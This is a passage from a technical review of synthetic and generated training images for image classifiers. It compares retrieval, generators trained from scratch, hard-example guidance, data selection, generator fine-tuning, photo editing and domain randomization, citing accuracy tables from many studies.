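A more serious limitation is that the inequality concerns how much information the images contain, not how much a given network learns from them. The CLIP model that Geng and colleagues fine-tuned had already trained on LAION-2B, so the retrieved aircraft images contained nothing it hadn't had a chance to learn. Yet training on them raised its accuracy by almost 18 points. Mirroring a photograph also adds no information, except the experimenter's knowledge that a mirrored cat is still a cat. But in *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), random mirroring raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from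 85.0% to 89.0%. A generator could help in the same way, so we can't use the inequality to decide whether synthetic images are useful.

A generator can also combine things that never appear together in its training set. If LAION-2B has pictures of flutes and of snowfields but none of a flute lying in snow, retrieval can't supply one, but a generator may be able to. Geng and colleagues suggest generating such combinations as the natural next step, but they didn't test it. Their captions mostly put each object in a plausible setting, for which real pictures are easiest to find.

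Two later studies report better results for synthetic images. *SynGallery* (2026) compares two kinds of training images for recognizing individual paintings: catalogue photographs, and synthetic views of the same paintings hanging in a gallery. With 12,403 training images in each case, models scored 73.47 on a measure of precision when trained on the gallery views and 67.18 when trained on the catalogue photographs. All the information about the paintings came from the photographs, but the synthetic views also showed how a picture on a wall looks from different positions. Such views presumably resemble the test images more closely than flat studio shots do.

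*Learning from Reasoning Failures via Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) built about 62,000 new training examples from questions about photographs that a vision-language model got wrong. Pairing the examples with synthetic images worked about as well as pairing them with real photographs, and slightly better on three of the tests. The choice of examples was the same in both cases, the control that Geng and colleagues had asked for. But the real photographs came from VizWiz, an existing set of questions and pictures, rather than from a search for the best matches among billions of images.

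Retrieval also requires access to the generator's training data, which may be private or proprietary. When Geng and colleagues ran their study, Stable Diffusion 1.x was the only modern family of text-to-image models with public training data, so their results cover only versions 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5. A newer generator would not necessarily do better, since Adamkiewicz and colleagues got their best training images from version 1.5 when they prompted with class names. The supply of real images is also limited. A search of all two billion captions for aircraft model names found only 139,000 usable pictures.

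### Generators that see only the classifier's training set

A pretrained generator has already learned from millions of outside images, and a gain in accuracy may come from that knowledge alone. Kua and Song removed this possibility by training every generator from scratch on the same real images as the classifier. The four generators were a variational autoencoder, which decodes random codes into rather blurry pictures, and three models that turn noise into pictures step by step: a standard diffusion model, a score-based variant and a flow-matching model. The classifiers were a ResNet-18, a plain vision transformer (ViT), Swin-T and ConvNeXt-V2. The six datasets were handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), CIFAR-10, the hundred-class CIFAR-100, skin lesions (DermaMNIST) and blood cells (BloodMNIST).

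They added between 0.2 and 8 synthetic images for each real one. Because they fixed the number of passes through the training set, a classifier with eight synthetic images per real one trained for nine times as many steps as one trained only on real images, and the extra steps alone could raise accuracy. As a control, they replaced the synthetic images with the same number of randomly recoloured and geometrically transformed copies of real photographs, and trained for the same number of steps. All runs except those on MNIST also used random crops and mirroring, including the runs with real images alone.

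The results for CIFAR-100, with all 45,000 training photographs, show how much depends on the classifier:

| Classifier | Real images only | + autoencoder, 1 per real | + score-based model, 1 per real | + transformed photographs, 1 per real | + score-based model, 8 per real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 76.7% | 72.6% | 75.9% | 76.9% | 76.3% |
| ViT | 58.7% | 59.0% | 63.1% | 61.3% | 72.0% |
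| Swin-T | 58.7% | 58.6% | 64.5% | 61.4% | 71.7% |
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 41.9% | 42.5% | 51.4% | 46.6% | 66.4% |

On CIFAR-100, ConvNeXt-V2 gained 24.5 points from eight synthetic images per real one, while the ResNet-18, by far the most accurate classifier to begin with, gained nothing. The same pattern held on CIFAR-10, and it fits the argument that a classifier already close to the best of its type has little left to gain. Even after their large gains, the other three classifiers remained less accurate than the ResNet-18 trained only on real images, so switching to ResNet-18 would have improved CIFAR-100 accuracy more than adding synthetic images did.

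Adding one transformed photograph per real image improved the three weaker classifiers about half as much as adding one image from the score-based model. The largest gains came at higher ratios, and Kua and Song conclude that ordinary augmentation achieved most of those gains too, with the same number of training steps. They therefore recommend ordinary augmentation as a standard comparison. It needs no generator, and a 24-point rise is hard to count as evidence for generated images when altered copies of the originals provide most of it.

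The pattern across classifiers did not hold on the skin lesions. The ResNet-18 was again the most accurate with real images alone, but it gained the most, rising from 78.4% to 82.8% with eight score-based images per real one. Transformed photographs raised it to 80.4%. For the other three classifiers at that ratio, all three noise-based generators lowered accuracy, while transformed photographs raised it. Two-thirds of the real lesions belong to a single class, but the generated images and the transformed photographs were both spread evenly over seven, so this mismatch can't explain why the transformed photographs did better with those three classifiers.

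### Estimating the gap from the classifiers' errors

Nobody can compute the total variation distance in Kua and Song's bound directly, but the classifiers themselves provide a lower limit. The images that a given classifier gets wrong are one of the sets that this distance covers, so its error rates on real and generated images can't differ by more than the distance:

d_TV ≥ |error on real images − error on generated images|

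For each generator, Kua and Song measured this difference for 36 classifiers, using the real test set and about 5,000 new generated images, and took the largest as the estimate. On CIFAR-10 the estimate was 0.77 for the autoencoder, 0.10 for the diffusion model, 0.06 for flow matching and 0.03 for the score-based model. Generators with larger estimates tended to help less on every dataset except Fashion-MNIST, where the four estimates were too close together to tell the generators apart.

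The distributions can differ greatly even when the estimate is low. Wang and colleagues trained a network to tell real CIFAR-10 images from those of another diffusion model, and it was right more than 98% of the time. With equal numbers of each kind, that implies a distance of at least 0.96. Kua and Song estimate only the part of the gap that changes how often classifiers make mistakes, which is probably why their estimate is informative about accuracy when the full distance is not. The estimate and the gain are not independent, however, because some of the same test errors enter both. Kua and Song also trained each generator only once per dataset and amount of real data, so some of the differences between generators may be due to chance.

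When Kua and Song gave the generators only a fifth of CIFAR-100, the estimate for the score-based model rose from 0.08 to 0.31. A generator trained from scratch therefore does worst when real images are scarce, which is when people most want extra ones. The ResNet-18 still benefited from the generated images, because it now had more room to improve. Its accuracy with 9,000 photographs was 51.1%. This rose to 55.4% with 9,000 added score-based images, 55.6% with 9,000 added transformed photographs, and 64.9% with 9,000 added new photographs. These three runs used the same number of images and training steps, so for this classifier the generated images raised accuracy about as much as transformed photographs did and less than a third as much as new ones.

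### How many generated images equal one real image

Wang and colleagues tried to turn such comparisons into an exchange rate. They measured accuracy while adding either real or synthetic images to a starting set of n real ones, fitted a curve to each, and worked out how many synthetic images gave the same accuracy as a given number of real ones. They summarized the answers as

m/n ≈ a^(n/u) · (b^(r/n) − 1)

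where r is the number of real images added, m the equivalent number of synthetic ones, and u a tenth of the full dataset. The constants a and b come from the fit. If a is below 1, synthetic images become more valuable as the starting set grows. If b is above 1, as it was in every case, each further synthetic image is worth less than the one before.

For CIFAR-10 and a generator trained only on the starting set, a was 0.88 and b was 2.53. From 5,000 photographs, adding 5,000 more is then worth about 6,700 synthetic images, or 1.3 for each real one. Adding 15,000 is worth about 67,000, or 4.5 for each. The next table applies the published formulas to the case where the real set doubles:

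| Dataset | Starting photographs | Synthetic images per added real one: generator trained on the starting set | The same: pretrained Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25,000 | 0.8 | 25 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 6,500 | 36 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 26,000 | 33 | 1.6 |
| BloodMNIST | 1,200 | 2.1 | – |
| BloodMNIST | 6,000 | 0.6 | – |

The number of synthetic images needed to match one real image ranges from below 1 to 36, so no single figure applies generally. Whether a pretrained generator or one trained on the dataset itself works better also depends on the dataset. CIFAR-10's pictures are small and simple enough for a generator to learn from the dataset itself, and the pretrained model's images fitted it less well. ImageNet's pictures are much more varied, and a generator trained on 100 of its classes produced distorted and repetitive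 images. For blood cells, Stable Diffusion 3 was useless because names such as "basophil" gave it too little information about what to draw.

Several entries are below 1, which would make a synthetic image more valuable than a real one. But Wang and colleagues state that real images are always worth more, and they offer the formulas only as rough guidance. The low values for BloodMNIST may have a real cause, since they added synthetic cells evenly across the classes and real ones in their original, uneven proportions. The low values for CIFAR-10 look like a poor fit. With 18,000 starting photographs, the formula makes one synthetic image worth about one real one. When Kua and Song added 18,000 score-based images to that many photographs, their ResNet-18 went from 90.2% to 90.9%, while adding 18,000 more photographs took it to 93.8%. They used a different generator and classifier, but their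 synthetic images produced only about a fifth of the gain from real ones.

The quality of the synthetic images mattered most when there were few real ones. For ten ImageNet animal classes, Wang and colleagues compared images that Stable Diffusion 2 made from plain prompts with images that Stable Diffusion 3 made from detailed captions. When classifiers were trained on synthetic images alone, the one trained on the Stable Diffusion 3 images was 12 points more accurate. Once the training set contained as many real images as synthetic ones, the difference was 0.06 points. Improving the generator may therefore help little in a project that already has plenty of photographs.

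### What a fair comparison must hold equal

A fair comparison needs equal training time as well as an equal number of images. Wang and colleagues compared synthetic images with ordinary augmentation on the full CIFAR-10 set. Random cropping alone gave 89.9% accuracy, slightly more than mirroring, and adding one synthetic image per real one gave 90.5%. But the synthetic images doubled the training set while the number of passes stayed the same, so that classifier trained for twice as many steps, which could easily explain its 0.6-point lead over cropping. The study also tested cropping and mirroring only separately, although nearly everyone uses them together. Kua and Song's transformed photographs avoid both problems.

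The selection and tuning procedures also have to match. Geng and colleagues applied the same filter to the synthetic and real images and chose the learning rate for each task by accuracy on real validation photographs. Had they filtered only the synthetic images, or tuned the training on one kind and reused the settings for the other, the comparison would have favoured one side. If a generator was prompted with captions of real photographs, or pretrained on billions of them, its images should be compared with a baseline that can use those photographs directly, unless they are unavailable.

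Generating images can also take much more computing time than retrieving the same number. Geng and colleagues needed 12 hours on 64 GPUs to generate a million images, then filtered out 70% of them. The 500,000 synthetic aircraft images that matched 15,000 retrieved ones therefore took roughly 1,300 GPU-hours. Geng and colleagues retrieved the aircraft images with a text search through captions. For other tasks they searched by meaning, but even that took only about 200 GPU-hours to prepare the captions and half a day on CPUs to build an index that works for any later task. Burg and colleagues spent 867 GPU-hours generating 390 images per class. Retrieving 130 per class took them 28.5 hours on a machine with no GPU, most of it waiting for downloads.

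## Experiments that steer or adapt the generator

When more images from a generator stop helping, researchers can try changing what it makes. Some steer it towards images that are hard for the classifier. Others make its output more like the real test images, either by fine-tuning the generator or by having it edit real photographs instead of generating whole images.

### Images the classifier finds hard

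Askari-Hemmat and colleagues call their method Deliberate Practice, after the idea that a musician improves by working on difficult pieces, not by repeating easy ones. They assume that the experimenter has a generator, the class names and a set of labelled real photographs for validation, but no real training images. The method has five steps:

1. Generate a starting set from class-name prompts and train the classifier on it.
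2. Test the classifier on the validation photographs at regular intervals.
3. When accuracy has stopped improving for a set number of tests, generate new images that the current classifier is unsure about.
4. Add them to the training set, keep the old ones, and go back to training and testing.
5. Towards the end, stop adding images and lower the learning rate.

Entropy measures how unsure the classifier is about an image:

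H = − Σ p(y) · log p(y)

Here p(y) is the probability the classifier gives to class y, and the sum runs over all classes. With two classes, a 50–50 prediction has an entropy of 0.69, and a 99–1 prediction has an entropy of 0.06.

To produce high-entropy images, the method changes the denoising process. At each step, a diffusion model in effect estimates the score, which is the direction in which a small change would make the noisy picture more probable given the prompt. Deliberate Practice adds a second direction:

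new score = score(x, prompt) + ω · ∇H(f(x̂))

The noisy picture is x, and x̂ is the model's rough guess, at that step, of the finished picture. The current classifier is f, and ∇H is the direction of change in x that raises the classifier's entropy fastest. ω sets the steering strength, and ω = 0 gives ordinary generation. The guesses are blurry, but colour and shape are visible early enough to affect the classifier's output.

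A simpler way to get such images is to generate a large pool and keep those with the highest entropy. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues compared this with using guidance to generate hard images directly. On the 100-class version of ImageNet, they added 130,000 hard images to 130,000 ordinary ones, using a pool of up to 2.4 million images for the filtering method. Generating hard images directly gave a larger gain with about a fifth of the computation, although each guided image takes 1.82 times as long to make as an ordinary one.

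The next table shows accuracy on real photographs for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Every classifier is a ViT-B trained for 100,000 steps, so only the training images differ.

| Images in total | Generated in advance | Deliberate Practice |
|---|---|---|
| 320,000 | 39.3% | 42.6% |
| about 650,000 | 42.5% | 47.9% |
| 1.3 million | 44.1% | 50.2% |
| 13 million | 45.6% | 51.2% |

Half of the 640,000 images that beat 13 million ordinary ones were themselves ordinary. Making the set therefore took about as long as making 900,000 ordinary images, a fourteenth of the time needed for 13 million. For ImageNet-100, according to the paper's text, 400,000 images matched the best ordinary result, which took 3 million. The paper's detailed results are more favourable, with 128,000 images giving 62.7% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for 4 million ordinary ones.

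This gain came from the guidance rather than from adding images during training. In ImageNet-100 runs with the same final number of images and the same number of steps, accuracy was 61.6% without guidance (ω = 0) and 68.0% with ω = 0.05. Accuracy was slightly lower at ω = 0.03 and 0.07 than at 0.05.

Deliberate Practice also reaches a plateau, with only one point gained by going from 1.3 million to 13 million images. With longer training and a lower guidance scale, the best run reached 55.1% with 9.1 million images. That is slightly more than Fan and colleagues got from 64 million images with class-name prompts, but training on real photographs gave 82.6%. The method needed far fewer images but hardly narrowed the gap with real data. Better prompts may narrow it more. On ImageNet-V2, the best run scored 49.3%, while Fan and colleagues reached 52.7% with 4 million unguided images made from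 captions of real photographs, although they trained for longer.

Training on the hard images, like training on other synthetic sets, gave better results on sketches and artworks than training on photographs. The best run scored 36.0% on ImageNet-Sketch and 57.2% on ImageNet-R, while the model trained on photographs scored 32.5% and 44.6%.

The method uses 50,000 labelled real photographs (5,000 for ImageNet-100) to decide when to add images. This doesn't seem to have inflated the results. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues also tested the classifier on ImageNet's real training photographs, which had played no part in its training, and it scored 55.7%. But anyone with 50,000 labelled photographs could also train on them, and the study doesn't show how much that would help.

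### Why hard examples help, and when they stop helping

The idea grew out of work on pruning, or discarding part of a training set. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, credit Sorscher and colleagues with showing in 2022 that pruning by difficulty can give higher accuracy with fewer examples. Difficulty there depends on how close an example lies to the boundary between the classes.

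A linear classifier shows why this can work. Suppose each example is a point whose correct label depends on which side of a flat boundary it lies. Points far from the true boundary do little to locate it, because many other boundaries also classify them correctly. Points close to it rule out most of those alternatives.

For this case, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues derive a formula for the test error. The classifier trains only on hard points, defined as those within a certain distance of a second boundary, the selector. The error depends on the number of points and dimensions, the share of points kept, and the angle between the selector and the true boundary. Selecting harder points lowers the error at first, but very strict selection raises it again.

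One reason for this reversal is that strict selection from a fixed-size pool leaves too few points to determine the boundary. The selector may also be slightly wrong, so that the points closest to its boundary are not the ones that would help the classifier most. A selector also becomes less useful as training continues. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues tracked generated images that the classifier misclassified when they were added, and found that it would have made fewer errors on them earlier in training. Deliberate Practice therefore always uses the current classifier as its selector. For the prompt "school bus", it first produced buses in odd colours or in grey, and later buses with unusual shapes and from unusual viewpoints.

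Real generators can also produce useless images, a problem the linear model leaves out. A classifier can be unsure about an image because it shows a bus from behind or because it shows nothing recognizable. In the pool experiment, accuracy rose and then fell as the selection became stricter, and the researchers suspect that unrecognizable images caused the fall.

Dohmatob (2026), in *Hard Way, The Only Way*, calculates that when examples are plentiful, it is best to train on only the 2N hardest, where N is the number of dimensions. This result assumes a perfect selector, correct labels and a squared-error loss. The test error then falls in proportion to 1/P instead of 1/√P, where P is the size of the original pool. With 40 dimensions and 40,000 examples, training on the 80 hardest should give an error roughly 20 times lower than training on the full set. Image classifiers may gain less, because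 the slow 1/√P rate is typical of losses such as squared error and they usually train with a different kind of loss.

When there are few examples relative to the number of dimensions, it is instead best to keep some fraction of the easiest examples if the selector is excellent, and to keep everything if it is mediocre.

Wrong labels can also reverse which examples are best to keep. In the theory of Dohmatob and colleagues, the training labels come from a boundary that may differ from the true one. With an excellent selector, it is best to keep the hardest examples if the two boundaries agree and the easiest if they differ. Intuitively, the wrongly labelled points all lie between the two boundaries, so a set of hard examples contains more of them. The researchers also simulated small and large datasets with accurate and inaccurate labels, and compared keeping hard examples with keeping random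 ones. Training on everything was best in all four cases except the large dataset with accurate labels.

They tested this on ImageNet photographs, using one pretrained model both to label the images and to judge their difficulty. Keeping the easy examples worked better when that model was trained on 160,000 photographs, while keeping the hard ones worked better when it was trained on 1.2 million. Because the images were real and only the labels were imperfect, the experiment covers just one of a generator's faults, wrong labels. It still suggests that a generator that draws butterflies for the dog breed "papillon" is a poor source of hard examples for that class.

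None of these linear models includes a difference in appearance between training and test images. They explain why a classifier might need fewer examples, but not why Deliberate Practice's plateau was more than five points higher than ordinary generation's. A likely reason is that the entropy term makes the generator produce views it would otherwise rarely produce, which improves its coverage of real photographs, though nobody has measured this directly.

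### Learning which images to keep

Experimenters choose selection rules such as "keep the hardest", but a second network could instead learn how much weight to give each training image. *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (Du, Zhao and Li, 2026) examines why this approach often disappoints.

At each step the classifier trains on a weighted batch, and the selection network then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on a validation set. If each image had its own weight w, the update would be

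w ← w + c · (a − ā)

The number a measures how well training on this image agrees with reducing the validation loss, ā is the weighted average of a over the batch, and c is a positive step size. Images that help more than average gain weight, which raises the average, so more of the others fall below it. Du and colleagues prove that if the values of a stayed constant, one image would end up with all the weight.

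Actual training is less extreme, but in batches of 64 or 256 images, a single image received 5% to 25% of the total weight. If one image in a batch of 64 has 25% of the weight and the others share the rest equally, the batch averages out noise only as well as 14 equally weighted images would. The selection network's training signal then becomes very noisy, though larger batches reduce the problem.

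The selection network also needs suitable information. Du and colleagues give it, among other things, each image's distance from its nearest neighbours in the training and validation sets, its distance from the centre of its class, and how often an earlier classifier learned and then forgot it. They tested the method on four benchmarks in which the real training images differ systematically from the test images, and added about as many synthetic images as there were real ones:

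| How the training images were selected or weighted | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No selection | 68.3% |
| CLIP similarity between image and class name | 68.3% |
| Filter by a classifier trained on the training images | 62.9% |
| Filter by a classifier trained on the validation images | 70.9% |
| Learned weights, from raw pixels | 68.2% |
| Learned weights, from the new features, batches of 64 | 71.0% |
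| Learned weights, from the new features, batches of 1,024 | 73.8% |

The CLIP filter had no effect here, and it had also missed the misshapen flutes in Geng and colleagues' work. The two methods that clearly helped both use validation images from the same distribution as the test images. With only five validation images per class, the gain from learned weights on three of the benchmarks fell from 7.6 points to 3.7. The weights also apply to the real training images, so part of the improvement may be unrelated to the synthetic ones.

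Karthikeyan and colleagues tried a filter that needs less computation on images from their own generator. They made twice as many images as there were real ones, then dropped the quarter of each class closest to its centre and the quarter farthest from it. With DINOv2 features this raised accuracy from 69.4% to 70.0%, and with the newer DINOv3 from 70.0% to 71.1%. With CLIP features it lowered accuracy by a point. The gains are small for a filter that discards half of the images, especially since the classifier kept improving when it was trained on all the images from the same generator.

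### Fine-tuning the generator

Fine-tuning a generator on real images from the task can enable it to produce kinds of images it never made before, which selecting from its output can't do. In *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification* (2023), an early large-scale example, Azizi and colleagues fine-tuned a text-to-image model on ImageNet photographs.

Most projects have far fewer images than that. *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (2026) describes two techniques for adapting a generator with only a few examples. Textual inversion leaves the network unchanged and learns a new input vector, in effect an invented word, that makes the generator draw the desired class. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, changes the network slightly by adding a small correction to a large weight matrix W:

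W′ = W + B · A

Training leaves W fixed and changes only the two narrow matrices B and A. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers, while a correction of rank 32 has only 64,000. Adaptation therefore takes little compute. *Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation with Diffusion Models for Downstream Vision Tasks* (2026) adapts the large model FLUX.2-dev to a rare class in 200 training steps on one graphics processor, using about 50 real images.

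DataDream (Kim et al., 2024) fine-tunes Stable Diffusion in this way on a handful of images per class, then trains a CLIP classifier on the real and generated images together. *Training-Free Synthetic Data Generation with Dual IP-Adapter Guidance* (2025) reran it on ten datasets with 16 real images per class. DataDream averaged 84.8%, compared with 80.2% for classifier tuning, an earlier method. The two methods were within a point of each other on five datasets, but DataDream was ahead by almost 17 points on another. The methods differ in more than the fine-tuning, so not all of this difference is due to the adapted generator.

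Gains from fine-tuning would be uneven if it helps mainly with things the generator can't already produce. Stable Diffusion can already produce most of ImageNet's classes, and on ImageNet Burg and colleagues gained only 0.3 points from fine-tuning over their best prompts.

Other work tries to match the synthetic and real distributions more directly. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues cite one such proposal, made by Yuan and colleagues in 2023. *Provably Improving Generalization of Few-Shot Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) works on the classifier as well as the generator. It groups real and synthetic images into clusters of similar pictures and penalizes the classifier for treating members of the same cluster differently, so that any remaining differences between real and synthetic images affect its predictions less. The full version also fine-tunes the generator, while a lighter version skips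 that step and uses 64 synthetic images per class instead of 500.

Karthikeyan and colleagues also added images from their generator, which had learned from the target dataset alone, to the real photographs. These are the results on ImageNet-100:

| Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Real photographs | 77.3% |
| Real, with Mixup (blended pairs of photographs) | 81.6% |
| Real + equal number from a generator given only class labels | 79.6% |
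| Real + equal number from a generator given DINOv2 features | 81.9% |
| Real + twice as many from the same generator | 82.2% |

The best mixture beat the best ordinary augmentation by 0.6 points. That is a small gain for training a diffusion model for more than a million steps, and the classifier may also have trained for more steps because its training set was larger. The study doesn't report results for Mixup and the generated images used together.

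### Editing real photographs

A generator can also edit part of a real photograph while keeping the scene, the viewpoint and most of the object unchanged. Stein, Eker and colleagues tested this on military vehicles in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026). They wanted a detector that would recognize camouflaged vehicles, but their 360 training photographs showed 15 types of vehicle without camouflage. They tested on 303 real photographs of camouflaged vehicles.

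Two open editing models, Qwen Image Edit and Flux.2 Dev, added camouflage to the training photographs according to written instructions. Stein and colleagues also tried a much cruder method, which was to draw parallel black bars across the photographs so that they covered 20% to 40% of the picture. This hides parts of the vehicle without looking anything like camouflage. The scores are mean average precision, from 0 to 100, on the camouflaged vehicles:

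| Share of altered images | Flux | Qwen | Qwen, fine-tuned | Black bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.8 | 56.8 | 56.8 | 56.8 |
| 25% | 61.4 | 69.9 | 67.5 | 62.6 |
| 50% | 55.5 | 61.5 | 64.9 | 62.8 |
| 75% | 48.6 | 63.8 | 60.3 | 57.8 |
| 100% | 30.0 | 54.9 | 60.5 | 54.7 |

A quarter of Qwen's images raised the score by 13.1 points, and the detector remained as good as before on vehicles without camouflage. Black bars raised the score by 5.8 points, so a good part of the benefit came from training on partly hidden vehicles. Using both was no better than using Qwen alone.

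Beyond 25% to 50%, a larger share of altered images usually lowered the score. Every mixture had 1,080 altered images and about the same number of training steps. Stein and colleagues varied the share by including each real photograph nine times in the 25% mixture, three times in the 50% mixture and once in the 75% mixture. The decline therefore shows the effect of training the detector on real photographs less often, but not the effect of adding more altered images.

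The choice of editor mattered most when the training set had no unaltered photographs. The detector trained only on Flux's images scored 30.0 on camouflaged vehicles and 28.4 on ordinary ones, where the baseline scored 86.6. Stein and colleagues conclude that it had learned to rely on traces of the editing. Training only on Qwen's images gave 54.9 on camouflaged vehicles, about the same as training on photographs with black bars. Those photographs keep the camera's texture outside the bars, which may make up for the lack of realistic camouflage.

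Attempts to remove the traces Flux left in the images failed. The camouflage it generated was sharper than the photograph around it, but blurring the camouflage made no clear difference, and passing the images through a second diffusion model lowered the score at the 25% share to 54.9. Removing the roughly 10% of images with visible faults, such as a missing gun barrel, didn't reliably help either.

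The results also depended on the type of camouflage. The next table is for a 25% share:

| Training images | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| Real + black bars | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| Real + Flux | 59.1 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| Real + Qwen | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| Real + Qwen, fine-tuned | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |

Branches and nets are common in photographs, and Qwen could already draw them. Multi-spectral camouflage is a specialized military covering that changes a vehicle's surface more than its outline, and neither editor drew it convincingly. Training on their images of it produced a lower score than training on real photographs alone.

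Fine-tuning corrected this. For each type of camouflage, Stein and colleagues collected real photographs of camouflaged vehicles, used Qwen to remove the camouflage, and trained a LoRA adapter to add it back. For multi-spectral camouflage they had only 14 such pairs. The score rose to 76.5, and to 79.8 when half the training images were edited. For foliage and netting, fine-tuning did not improve the score at the 25% share. This supports the idea that fine-tuning is worthwhile when the generator lacks the concept and otherwise adds little.

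The multi-spectral test has 69 photographs, and the score of 76.5 has a standard deviation of 6.4 across three runs, so only the result for the 50% share clearly exceeds the baseline. The researchers used one kind of detector and chose the best version of each detector by its performance on vehicles without camouflage. They used their 75 real photographs of camouflaged vehicles only to fine-tune the editor. Adding them to the detector's training set would have been simpler, but the researchers don't report how well that would have worked.

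### Telling the network which pixels to use

Anyone who edits a photograph can identify the pixels that changed. Ordinary training ignores this information, so the classifier must learn without it which parts of the image matter. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (Nagano, Fujii and colleagues, 2026) uses it as an extra training signal.

They start from an existing method, ALIA, which uses a generative model to change a photograph's background and leave the main object alone. They compare the picture before and after, pixel by pixel, and an automatic threshold divides the pixels into changed and unchanged. The result is a mask M, which is 1 where the picture stayed the same and 0 where it changed. The classifier then trains on

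total loss = classification loss + α · ‖(1 − M) ⊙ ∇f‖²

The gradient ∇f measures how much the score for the correct class would change if each pixel changed slightly. Multiplying it by 1 − M keeps only its values at the edited pixels, so the second term is large when the classifier's answer depends on those pixels. The number α sets the strength of the penalty.

Nagano and colleagues tested this on CUB (bird species), iWildCam (wild animals photographed by different cameras in different places), and Waterbirds, which was designed to mislead classifiers. In the Waterbirds training images, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land, so a classifier can do well in training by relying on the background. All the networks were ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet.

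| Training | CUB | iWildCam | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 70.8% | 75.0% | 62.2% |
| CutMix (patches pasted between photographs) | 68.0% | 77.2% | 63.4% |
| Edited backgrounds | 71.7% | 83.5% | 71.4% |
| Edited backgrounds + penalty | 72.0% | 84.4% | 80.7% |

The penalty added 9.3 points on the dataset with misleading backgrounds (the paper's text gives 9.6), without any new images, and less than one point on the other two datasets. Du and colleagues also tested their learned weights on Waterbirds with edited images, and accuracy rose from 70.1% to 81.8%. The two methods reached nearly the same accuracy, although Du and colleagues reweight whole images using a validation set and the penalty discounts parts of each image.

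Nagano and colleagues also tested whether the mask itself was responsible for the gain. They trained a network to locate birds using CutMix images, for which the exact origin of every pixel is known. The network scored 62.3 without the penalty and 65.1 with it. A random mask reduced the score to 60.5, and penalizing all pixels equally reduced it to 61.1. The mask does not have to be perfect. In the experiments with edited photographs, enlarging or shrinking the protected area by up to 30% lowered the score by less than a point.

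The penalty works only if the edited pixels are irrelevant to the label, as when the editor puts a new background behind a bird. In the camouflage experiment, however, the editor changed the surface of the vehicle, so the same penalty would have taught the detector to ignore the object it was supposed to recognize. A wholly generated picture has no unedited pixels, so it would need some other way of marking where the object is.

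## Rendered and procedural images built for variation

Researchers who write the procedure that generates their images control the position of every object and the look of every surface. Some vary the appearance so widely that it no longer matters whether any image looks real, while others aim for realism.

### Random colours, lights and clutter

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, wanted a robot to find a small object on a table from a single webcam picture. They trained a network to output the object's coordinates, using only images from a fast, crude renderer. For each image, their program placed the object among up to ten others and gave every surface, including the table, floor and robot, a random colour, colour gradient or checker pattern. It also changed the lights and moved the camera slightly.

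They limited the randomization. The simulated table had a fixed height, and the camera stayed within a 10 by 5 by 10 cm box around a position that roughly matched the real one. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), engineers usually work this way, building a simulator close to the real setting and only then randomizing it.

On 480 real webcam pictures of eight simple shapes, the networks located the object with an average error of about 1.5 cm. The error on simulated images was 0.3 to 0.5 cm, so a distribution gap remained, but the networks were accurate enough for grasping. Using two of the more reliable networks, a robot picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

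To see which kinds of variation mattered, Tobin and colleagues removed them one at a time, with 20,000 training images in every case. The table gives the average error on real pictures in centimetres:

| Training images | Object alone | Other objects present | Object partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full randomization | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| No added noise | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Fixed camera | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
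| No other objects | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

Leaving the other objects out of the training images hardly mattered when the real table was empty, but it made the network nearly useless on a cluttered one. With 10,000 training images, accuracy also fell sharply when the program used fewer than 1,000 different sets of textures. With 1,000 sets, 10,000 images gave about the same accuracy as 1,000 images, so having ten times as many object positions added almost nothing when textures were reused.

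Tremblay, Prakash and colleagues (2018), in *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data*, applied the idea to finding cars in street photographs. To make their cartoon-like training images, they rendered 36 car models from random angles, covered them with pieces of random photographs, and pasted them over other random photographs. They also added "flying distractors" (cones, spheres, trees and other shapes) that the detector has to ignore.

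With 50,000 such images, their detector reached an average precision of 73.7 out of 100 on real photographs from KITTI, a standard driving dataset. Keeping the lighting constant lowered the score to 67.6, the largest drop. Removing the random textures from the cars lowered it to 69.0, and halving the number of textures from 8,000 to 4,000 lowered it to 71.5. Removing the distractors lowered it by about one point.

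### Why unrealistic images can work

*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) gives a formal account. Suppose that two independent things determine an image o(x, e): x, which matters for the task, such as an object's position, and e, which doesn't, such as its texture. Training on randomized images then minimizes

average over x, e and y of ℓ( f(o(x, e)), y )

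where f is the network, y the label and ℓ the loss on one image. If y does not depend on e, this pushes the network towards predictions that ignore e.

Varying a school bus's appearance at random works differently from making it look realistic. If a renderer paints every bus the same convincing yellow, with the same slight plastic sheen, the network can learn to rely on the sheen, which won't help it recognise buses in photographs. If the renderer gives each bus a random colour and finish, the network can't use either to identify buses in training and has to rely on shape. The random finishes need not include the real one, as long as the network learns to ignore finishes in general. This may explain why the method works even though cartoonish renderings and photographs hardly overlap as distributions. The theory of Odunlami and colleagues gives no guarantee in that case without further conditions.

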